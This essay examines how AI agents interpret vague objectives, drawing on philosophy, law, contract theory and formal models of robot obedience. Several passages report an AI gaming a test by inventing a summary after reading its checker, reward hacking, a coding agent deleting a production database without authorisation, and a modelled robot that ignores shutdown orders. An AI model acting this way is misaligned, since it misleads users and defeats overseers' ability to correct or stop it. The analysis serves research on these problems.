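# Human judgement and responsibility when AI systems interpret objectives

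## What is the difference between executing an instruction and interpreting an objective?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or access to a computer's files, and chooses its own steps towards the goal. People usually state these goals in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. Interpreting an objective means deciding what a stated goal requires when its wording allows more than one course of action. Literal execution means doing exactly what an instruction specifies, regardless of what its author wanted. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of the interpretation people should do themselves, and about who is responsible for the outcome when they leave it to an agent.

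A developer builds the model, a deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation, and a user gives it a task. The principal is the person or institution that the agent acts for and that may set or change its goal. The principal is often the user, but when an employee gives a task to a company's agent, the principal is arguably the company.

### One folder, cleaned twice

Suppose a researcher wants to "clean up the project folder". The folder holds 900 files from a study that ended a year ago: temporary files, three versions of a budget, some signed consent forms, and forty interview recordings that take up most of the disk space.

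She could run an old script that deletes every temporary file and every file that nobody has opened for 180 days. It would delete the temporary files, but also the consent forms and the recordings, because nobody has opened those since the study ended. The script would be doing exactly what its rule specifies. The person who wrote the rule decided what counts as clutter without ever seeing this folder, and anyone who can read ten lines of code can find out what the rule is.

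She could also type the same five words to an agent, without giving it any rule to follow. The agent lists the files, opens some, and decides which should stay. It might keep the newest budget and delete the other two. It might move the recordings to an archive, or delete them because it has found transcripts. Any of these actions would count as cleaning up and would be consistent with her instruction.

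OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a tidier desktop and an assistant that deletes all the files. It classes this as pursuing the wrong objective, as distinct from an execution error, in which the model understands the task but does it badly, for instance by giving a wrong medication dosage. OpenAI wants models to avoid misreading objectives by working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking where appropriate. It addresses execution errors with measures such as avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty. A model can carry out an instruction flawlessly while misreading the objective, so checking the work against the instruction will not always expose the mistake.

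### Four decisions

The agent working in the folder makes decisions that the script does not. It decides what the words mean, including whether "clean up" covers deleting, archiving or only sorting, and whether "the project folder" includes a subfolder that belongs to another team. It also chooses subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to the goal. If the subgoal is to free disk space, the recordings are the first candidates for removal, but if it is to make things easy to find, forty files in one subfolder are not a problem.

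The agent then decides what must not be sacrificed. The request doesn't mention the consent forms or a colleague's half-finished draft, though the researcher would have said "obviously not those" if anyone had asked. The agent also decides whether to check with her before it deletes anything, after a first sort, or only at the end. That choice should depend on how likely a misreading is and how much harm it would do. Timing matters for a step like deletion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database without authorisation, at a time when code changes were supposed to have stopped.

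"Decision" is a loaded word for what a machine does. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adds an asterisk to the word when it means the output of an AI system, to distinguish it from a person's decision. The asterisk is clumsy in running prose, but the distinction still matters. An agent's decision is a selection among courses of action, and the word by itself does not imply understanding or will.

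The script and the agent are at opposite ends of a scale of interpretation. If the agent is told to delete every temporary file older than thirty days, it has almost nothing to interpret. If it is told to remove duplicates, it must decide whether two copies of a report with different dates on the title page are duplicates. If it is told to get the folder ready for a new colleague, nearly everything is left to its interpretation.

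A system can choose its own steps without being far along this scale. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper from OpenAI, mentions Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess, as an earlier kind of agent that did not reason through language. Deep Blue chose its own moves, but the rules of chess left it no latitude over what counted as winning. A system asked to clean up a folder has no comparable rules defining what counts as clean.

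### How an agent works

A present-day agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes how other software runs the model in a loop. The model takes in the goal and the context, plans some steps, and calls a tool, such as a search or a piece of code. It reads the result, assesses whether the goal has been reached, and repeats the loop if not. A memory of past steps carries over between rounds. In OpenAI's version, the software adds each tool's output to the conversation and runs the model again until the model produces a message that ends its turn.

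In the folder, the first call might return 900 file names and the fifth a warning that the disk is nearly full. The model produces each step from the request and everything it has found so far. Its interpretation of "clean up" can therefore change during the task, and the disk warning can turn a sorting job into a deleting job. Interpretation is one of four features that Davidovic singles out in these agents, along with initiative, goal-oriented behaviour and dynamic memory.

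The language model also lets people state the goal in plain words. In earlier systems, a developer had to program the goal beforehand or train the system on it. Davidovic, who writes about military software, gives the example of a surveillance system that raises an alert when something crosses a perimeter or a battery runs low, because somebody anticipated those conditions and coded them. A commander could not tell such a system, halfway through an operation, that she now wants to know which of several trucks has a hostage in it. An agent built on a language model can take that sentence as its goal. Davidovic's battlefield examples are partly conjecture (she grants that there is no public evidence that the commercial platform she discusses is built around a language model), but the contrast does not depend on them, since the researcher with the folder also states a goal without writing code.

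Developers intend their agents to fill gaps in instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes settings in which the company expects the model to supply missing details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. But OpenAI's own evaluations put overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document and don't separately measure how well the models interpret vague requests.

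### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered what happens when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but communicate it incompletely. Once started, a machine may act too fast and irrevocably for people to learn what they need in time to interfere effectively. If they use such a machine, Wiener warned, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

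One of his illustrations is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is the old story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son.

These are failures of literal execution, like the script's. Interpretation can prevent some of them. A manager who understood what the owner wanted would have stopped the line. But an agent that infers a purpose from its instructions can settle on one that only resembles the intended purpose, and this error is harder to spot because nobody wrote the inferred purpose down. Wiener came close to this point with a comparison to slavery. He observed that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and wholly subservient, but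 that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

His condition about speed and irrevocability still distinguishes cases well. The researcher has time to object if an agent moves the recordings to an archive, but not if it deletes the only copies.

### What an agent might align with

The phrase "really desire" is itself ambiguous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares Wiener's wording with later formulations based on human values or the user's intentions, and observes that these are different things. He distinguishes six targets that a designer might choose for a system. To illustrate the differences, suppose the research team promised its interviewees that it would destroy the recordings after a year.

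| Target | What the agent does, in Gabriel's terms | What it has to work out in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Little beyond the ordinary sense of "clean up" |
| Expressed intentions | What the user intends it to do | What result the researcher had in mind, given her words, the files and the customs of her workplace |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows that she prefers | What her habits indicate, for instance that she has never deleted a recording |
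| Informed or ideal preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | What she would ask for if she remembered the promise |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Whether keeping the recordings would do her good or harm |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | What the team owes to the interviewees |

Agents further down the table must do more interpretation, and of a different kind. An agent at the top needs little more than a sense of language, but it takes instructions literally. Gabriel cites an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which scored well by going round in circles for ever and never finished the race. He reports that technical researchers largely agree that nobody wants extreme literalness. Working out the intention behind an instruction is much harder,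 however, and may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. An agent that understands an intention perfectly can still serve a bad one, since intentions may be misinformed or harmful.

An agent that relies on revealed preferences infers what a person wants from what she does, but any stretch of behaviour is consistent with many different aims. A researcher who has never deleted a recording may want to keep them all, or she may never have got round to deleting any. Behaviour also gives little evidence about what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it.

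An agent that follows informed preferences must correct what it observes, and somebody has to choose the correction. Following interests or values directly requires evaluative judgement. Gabriel favours guiding principles that combine some direction by the user with fixed constraints, but he acknowledges that this leaves open which principles to use and who selects them. Fixed constraints can even reduce how much an agent has to interpret. A rule against deleting any file without a backup may rest on moral concern for other people, yet it leaves less to interpret than the instruction "clean up" does.

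### Judging, overseeing, approving

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several ways a person can stay involved in an agent's work. The researcher exercises judgement when she herself weighs the promise to the interviewees against the value of the data and decides what happens to the recordings. She exercises oversight when she watches the agent's log, ready to correct or stop the agent, whether or not she weighs anything again. She gives approval when she clicks "proceed" on a notice that the agent has selected 212 files for deletion.

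She may think for an hour before clicking to approve a deletion, or not think at all. She can also exercise judgement without approving any particular deletion, by writing in the original request that the recordings must stay. Davidovic finds the same ambiguity in international talks on military AI. Nearly all participants want people to stay involved, but some mean control, others deliberation, and others only that the system should preserve human intent.

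Li and colleagues divide the question slightly differently, into who checks the work, who signs it off, and who may set or revise the goal. On their account, software can take over a check once people have validated it, while authority over the goal stays with a person or institution. A second program could confirm that every deleted file has a backup, but the principal would still decide whether the recordings should have one at all, given the promise. The mathematics elsewhere in their paper concerns what can be learned from a system's own records, and does not prove this claim about who ought to have authority.

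### Four senses of "responsible"

If the agent deletes the recordings a month before the promised date, with no copies and the analysis unfinished, someone might ask who is responsible. Porter and colleagues, who build on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separate four things that question might mean.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind because it requires only being a cause of the loss. On their test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the loss. The agent's deletion, the researcher's request and the deployer's choice to give the agent permission to delete all qualify. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position, such as an administrator's duty to keep backups.

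Moral responsibility requires more of a person. She must have helped cause the outcome, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. If she meets these conditions, it is fair to ask for her reasons. She is to blame only if she also failed in a duty or in the care that people owe one another. A researcher who had no warning that the agent could delete files permanently might well have helped cause the loss without being to blame for it.

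Legal liability has its own conditions, which vary by branch of law. In common-law countries, negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind the duty covers. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability in general, but *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without helping to cause the harm, as when an employer is held responsible for an employee's wrong.

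The agent can be a cause and can have tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system has no moral or legal duties and cannot be liable or blameworthy, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Other writers reach the same conclusion on the ground that it lacks consciousness or understanding. If they are right, an inquiry into the lost recordings must also examine the people and institutions around the agent, and it will usually find more than one who could have prevented the loss. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent authorised to buy things. The deployer could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to delegate the purchasing. In the case of the folder, the deployer could have required confirmation before any permanent deletion, and the researcher could have made a copy first.

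## Why build systems that interpret at all?

The researcher could also have written a longer instruction that named the consent forms, the recordings, her colleague's draft and the other team's subfolder, leaving the agent with almost nothing to interpret. The case for building systems that interpret starts from the claim that she could never have listed everything that mattered.

### Contracts with gaps

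Economists and lawyers know this problem from employment and trade. An ideal agreement between a principal and the person she hires would fix the reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and they have accepted for several decades that people can't routinely write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the argument to AI, with the reward function in place of the contract. A reward function is a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns to maximise that score.

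Contracts have gaps for mostly mundane reasons. The people who draft them can't think of everything, and at some point adding another clause isn't worth the time it takes. Some things that matter to them are impossible to describe unambiguously or to prove to a court. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a contract that looks complete may not be. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't oblige the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, though the contract states neither exception.

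Designers of AI systems also overlook things and run out of time, and they want some things that no known technique can teach a system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Researchers still start from this premise. The formal model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true objective is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent works towards an approximation. Because this is an assumption, the model is not independent evidence for Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's conclusion.

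People manage with incomplete contracts because they don't read them literally. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A worker whose contract pays her per box and doesn't mention vases walks around it. She knows her contract has implied terms, which custom and the courts supply, and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks the vase. She also knows that the implied terms have limits, and that nobody will expect her to finish the work if her employer locks her out.

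A rule against breaking things would not be enough. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing the complete contract. They want systems that can work out what the people around them would condemn in a new situation.

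The analogy between workers and AI systems is weaker when it comes to motive. A worker fears dismissal and feels shame, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such outside penalties seem hard to transfer to a machine. They suggest that designers could make a system count as a loss any action it predicts people would judge wrongful.

If gaps are inevitable, somebody has to fill them, but it doesn't follow that the agent should. In contract law, a judge often fills them, and economists study which party should have authority over matters the contract doesn't cover. The reason to let the agent fill some gaps is practical, since it may be the only one present when the vase appears.

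### Satisfying the words

A system that follows only the literal wording of a task, or only the test used to evaluate it, can meet that standard and still defeat the task's purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but developers or users did not intend it.

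In one of eight test settings, a model had to complete a few small tasks and save the answers to a file. One task was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. The instructions mentioned that a program would check loosely for an answer to every task in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, found the empty file, read the checking program, and made up a summary in the right format, which scored well. Anyone who asks for a summary would rather hear that the article is missing than receive an invented summary.

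A longer instruction did help here. When the researchers added a line telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of gaming in this setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. But they wrote that line knowing which problem they had built into the test. They also tried banning particular exploits, and they warn that such bans would probably work less well in real use, where nobody knows every exploit in advance.

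A system that interprets well must both work out what a person wants and act on it. The boat in CoastRunners that circled for points had no general knowledge of what a race is. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that it scored on average 20% more than human players while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts this case with newer language models, which can often describe what their designers wanted and still exploit the scoring. The best-known formal argument for interpretation concerns how a system works out what a person wants, and assumes that the system will then act on it.

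### A robot that may disobey

A system that walks round a vase isn't disobeying an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defends the bolder claim that a system should sometimes disobey an explicit order. The paper uses "robot" for any autonomous system.

At each step in Milli and colleagues' supervision model, a human orders an action and a robot carries out either that action or a different one. They share a reward, so whatever is good for the human counts as good for the robot. Each action has a list of features, such as time and cost, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to learn them from her orders. In the general version, actions at one step can change the situation at the next, but most of the results use a simpler version in which each step is independent of the others.

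Milli and colleagues call the human noisily rational, meaning that she orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. As β falls towards zero, she becomes certain to order the best action, and as it grows without limit, her orders become random. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

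Milli and colleagues compare two ways of building the robot. A blindly obedient robot carries out the latest order. An inferring robot treats all the orders so far as evidence about the weights, estimates them, and takes the action that is best on that estimate. The measure of comparison is the autonomy advantage, the extra reward that the human can expect because the robot chose for itself:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

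Here R is the reward and E is the expected value. The obedient robot always takes the ordered action, so its Δ is always zero. A robot can have a positive Δ only if it sometimes disobeys.

The optimal inferring robot averages over all the weights the human might have, according to their probability given her orders. For this robot, Δ is never negative at any step (Theorem 1). Obeying is always one of the options, so a robot that takes the option with the highest expected reward can't do worse in expectation than one that always obeys, though it can still do worse on a particular occasion.

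According to Theorem 3, the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never errs, the action she orders is the best one under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she does err, a robot that initially gave the true weights some probability will learn enough to recognise some of her errors.

### Five orders for A, one for B

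Suppose a person picks the better of two routes to work 80% of the time, and the robot starts with no idea which is better. An order for A is four times as likely if A is the better route (0.8 against 0.2), so each order for A multiplies the odds that A is better by four, and each order for B divides them by four. After five orders for A and then one for B, the odds are 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1, so the robot takes A and disobeys the sixth order.

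If the better route saves ten minutes, the expected gain from disobeying that day is 9.9 minutes. Once the robot has learned which route is better, it follows four orders out of five and disobeys the one that is wrong. That saves ten minutes on one day in five, or an average of two minutes a day. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 2, which shows that if a robot's estimate settles on the true weights, its advantage approaches the maximum possible and it ends up obeying only correct orders.

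The robot disobeys even when the evidence is modest. If an order for B came third, after two for A, the odds would be only 4 to 1 in favour of A, yet the robot would disobey and be wrong one time in five. When people err more, the robot has more mistakes to correct but learns less from each order. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a more irrational human made the final advantage larger, but it took longer to reach.

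Now suppose that the person ordered B on the sixth day because route A was closed. The robot's model allows for a better route and for slips, but it cannot represent a closure. The robot calculates the same odds of 256 to 1, takes A, and meets a barrier. This time it was wrong to disobey. The odds don't reflect the risk of this error because they compare only the possibilities in the model.

### When the robot's model is wrong

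Milli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". They tested several kinds of wrong model, mostly with a simpler robot that uses maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the weights under which the orders it has received are most probable.

When this robot's model lacked features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Its advantage could turn negative, meaning the human would have done better with a robot that obeyed blindly. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model. It still reached the maximum advantage eventually, because it could learn that the extra features didn't matter.

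Adding the missing feature can change the robot's decision in the route example. Suppose its model includes a one-in-twenty chance that A is closed on a given day, and the first five orders have made it practically certain that A is better when open. An order for B is either a mistake on an open day (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19) or a sound response to a closure (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). The odds in favour of A drop from 256:1 to just under 5:1. If driving into a closure wastes an hour and A otherwise saves ten minutes, the robot should now obey.

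A robot can also misjudge how rational the human is. Milli and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to what the maximum-likelihood robot does, but that it can change what the optimal robot does. In the route example, the maximum-likelihood robot goes only by the orders, so after five orders for A followed by one for B, it picks A whether it assumes the person is right 80% or 60% of the time. The optimal robot also uses its prior information. Suppose a map had given it odds of 10 to 1 in favour of B. If it assumes that the person is right 80% of the time, it ends at about 26 to 1 for A and disobeys the sixth order. If it assumes 60%, it gives the orders much less weight, ends at about 2 to 1 for B, and obeys. A robot that overestimates this person's rationality therefore disobeys her latest order because it trusts her earlier ones too much.

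Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the simpler robot, even though it is not optimal. It is also at least as obedient to the first order as any other inferring robot, provided the designer limits how large its estimated weights can get. They use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and calculates the share it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share is well below one, the robot's model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when the model was correct.

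They conclude from these results that designers should aim in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders. In the meantime, robots should err on the side of obedience, because models of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. They also advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This is sound advice, but somebody still has to think of road closures, so designers listing features face the same problem as the researcher who couldn't finish the list. An agent built on a large language model has an advantage here because it has learned from text that mentions closures and much else. But it has no explicit list of weighted features, so the theorems don't directly apply to it.

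### A written goal as evidence

A robot can also treat a written goal as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on terrain without lava. If the robot later encounters lava and treats her reward function as the definition of what she wants, it may drive into the lava.

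A robot that treats the formula as evidence of her aims considers the terrain she tested it on. A formula that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her omission is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The method formalises this by assuming that the better a formula's resulting behaviour serves a designer's true aims in the test environment, the more likely she is to choose it. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of aims she might have had, then prefers a path that does tolerably well even under the least favourable of them.

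The same reasoning could apply to the 180-day script from the folder example. If its author was thinking of folders that held only drafts and temporary files, an exception for signed consent forms would have made no difference in those folders, so the lack of one is weak evidence that she wanted such forms deleted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps in which lava covered 5% of the ground. Robots that used it avoided lava better than robots that took the formula literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain. Both kinds of robot did worse when the formula relied on a classifier that sorted everything into grass, dirt or target. A robot that avoids the unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. And the method can't be expected to work unless the aims the robot considers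 include one close to the true aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

### What the theorems take for granted

Theorem 1 depends on a correct model, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much with a small game in the same supervision model. In the game, there is a 10% chance that programmers have made a sign error in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, while no outcome is worth more than 2. The loss lowers the expected total by 2.5, so no set of orders can make that total positive. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the order. If the programmers hard-code obedience to that order, the human can get an expected reward of 0.9, but even this fails when the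 robot can avoid the situations in which shutdown is possible.

Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on an entire model of human values being right. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being over whether it is a feature or a bug that a robot that infers what people want treats shutdown only as evidence of their wishes. The two sides are not far apart in practice, since a designer could let a system interpret most of its instructions but exempt the order to stop from interpretation.

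The theorems also assume that the human knows what she values and that the robot only needs to correct her slips. But sometimes the assistant knows something the human doesn't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that can override an instruction to prevent harm. One outcome of the model is what Hornig calls a safety trap, in which the system avoids harm indefinitely and never achieves what the human wanted.

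The largest assumption is that the human and the robot share a reward. That reward leaves out everyone except the person giving the orders, so the interviewees whose recordings are in the folder would count only as far as the researcher cares about them. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the reward depends on the situation and what the robot does, but not on who chose the action, so being overruled does not in itself make the human worse off.

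Many people would dispute that. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) agree in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does what it is asked is not useful and may be unsafe, but they consider it irresponsible to deny people the final decision, at least in some situations. A positive Δ means the person can expect a better result if the robot departs from her orders. Whether the robot may do so depends on who is entitled to decide, and some reasons for leaving the decision with her are unrelated to results.

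## In what sense is interpretation value-laden?

One of those reasons is that interpreting an objective involves value judgements, and that value judgements belong to people. The first half has much better support than the second. The argument for it starts from the old observation that no rule contains complete instructions for its own use.

### Why a rule does not apply itself

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. His numbers up to 1000 fit "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" equally well. The teacher could give him a second rule for understanding the first, but he could misread that one too. Wittgenstein's answer is that following a rule is a practice,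 and people with the usual training write 1002 without interpreting anything.

The pupil's mistake isn't a moral one, so the example shows only that words alone don't determine how they should be applied. The example is also a reason not to exaggerate the problem, because a language model has learned from an enormous record of human practice and can continue the series correctly with 1002.

Interpreting a rule can require a choice between values. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H.L.A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car clearly falls within what he calls the rule's core. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in its penumbra, where a judge can't deduce the answer from the word "vehicle". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart calls this feature of rules open texture and gives two causes. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination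 of facts, and their aim is unsettled until a case requires them to settle it. The people who banned vehicles wanted a peaceful park. Until a child turns up with an electric toy car, they haven't decided how much peace to give up for children's enjoyment, so whoever decides the case has to choose between the two.

Hart's second cause is a problem for the idea that an agent can work out what its principal wants. Milli and colleagues' robot infers weights that the human already has. But the researcher with the project folder may never have compared the value of her recordings with that of disk space. If so, an agent that acts on her supposed preference has partly made the decision for her.

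Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that purpose matters in core cases as well. Suppose local patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagines a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man has nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. On a literal reading, only the first man has broken the rule, although it was surely meant for people like the second. The project folder could contain a similar case, such as a file that is named like a temporary file but holds the only copy of an interview because a program crashed.

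Frederick Schauer (2008) defends Hart in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. He argues that the memorial is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" does cover it. Whether officials should then follow the wording or the purpose is a further question, which legal systems can answer differently. Officials who keep to the wording are more predictable and have less power, but they sometimes reach absurd results. If Schauer is right, choosing between literal execution and interpretation already means choosing between values.

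### What a mistake costs

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that values enter even into questions that look purely factual. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

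It applies directly to an agent whose manager has told it to flag urgent messages. Suppose the agent gives a message a probability p of being urgent. A false alarm costs C_false and a missed urgent message costs C_miss. If the agent flags the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, and if it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper option when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

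The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The instruction doesn't specify how much worse one error is than the other, so the agent has to decide.

The difference is large in practice. For example, an inbox might hold 200 messages, of which 10 have an 80% chance of being urgent, 40 have a 20% chance and 150 have a 2% chance.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
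|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 10 | 50 |
| Expected false alarms | 2 | 34 |
| Expected urgent messages missed | 11 | 3 |
| Expected cost if each error costs 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm 1 | 101 | 61 |

Both columns use the same probabilities, so the agent couldn't choose between them by estimating those probabilities more accurately. A developer also can't stay neutral by leaving the threshold at 0.5, because that treats the two errors as equally bad.

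Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected to Rudner that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2. Whoever is right, Jeffrey's proposal is of limited use to the manager. The agent could print a percentage beside each message, but then she would have to read 200 percentages, and she delegated the job to avoid that kind of work.

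The agent could also ask her for the ratio or infer it from the messages she has answered quickly in the past. The ratio is then a fact about her, which the agent can get right or wrong without needing values of its own. Interpretation is value-laden here in the modest sense that the right reading depends on how somebody weighs the outcomes. This doesn't settle whose weighing counts. If the agent fails to flag a tenant's message about a gas leak, the tenant suffers most of the harm, and the manager's past behaviour may not reflect that harm.

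### When principles conflict

Few instructions can be reduced to a single ratio. Developers train language models partly on choices between two responses to the same request. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one. Sometimes the developer's principles conflict or favour neither response, so the annotator has to use discretion.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured this latitude in two public datasets of human choices between responses, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair, if either, each principle favoured. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the other 80–85%, either no principle favoured a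 response, or there was what Buyl and colleagues call consensus, where at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it.

They then measured how often annotators chose against a consensus. They also ranked the principles for each annotator, based on which one the annotator tended to side with when two conflicted. The last two columns of the table give the share of principle pairs that a model ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators. Two random rankings would differ on about half of the pairs.

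| Annotator | Chose against consensus, HH | Chose against consensus, PKU | Ranked differently from people, HH | Ranked differently from people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
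| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

A reward model learns to predict annotators' choices, and developers use its scores to train a language model. The reward model in the table reproduced people's priorities fairly well, but the language model trained with a reward model did not. A coin toss would go against the consensus half the time, so Llama-3's figures may mean that this small model handled the question badly rather than that it held unusual values.

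Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus of the principles, which seems too strong. The human annotators did not work from these 21 principles, and a consensus can rest on just one of them if the other twenty favour neither option. GPT-4o's very low arbitrariness figures show mainly that it agreed with its own readings of the principles, as the paper acknowledges.

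The PKU annotators also recorded which response was more helpful and which was safer, and these judgements provide a baseline for the ranking figures. The priorities implied by their helpfulness choices differed from those implied by their overall choices on 25.6% of pairs, and those implied by their safety choices differed on 32.1%. GPT-4o was therefore about as far from people's overall judgement as their judgement of helpfulness was. The study does establish that a list of principles leaves many choices open, and that different annotators make those choices according to different priorities.

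### Different readers of the same document

A developer's published specification is much more detailed than a list of 21 principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew pairs of legitimate values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write a request that set each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the company's board promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value.

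At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The differences partly depended on which company developed the model. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency. Zhang and colleagues were searching for hard cases, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree about ordinary requests.

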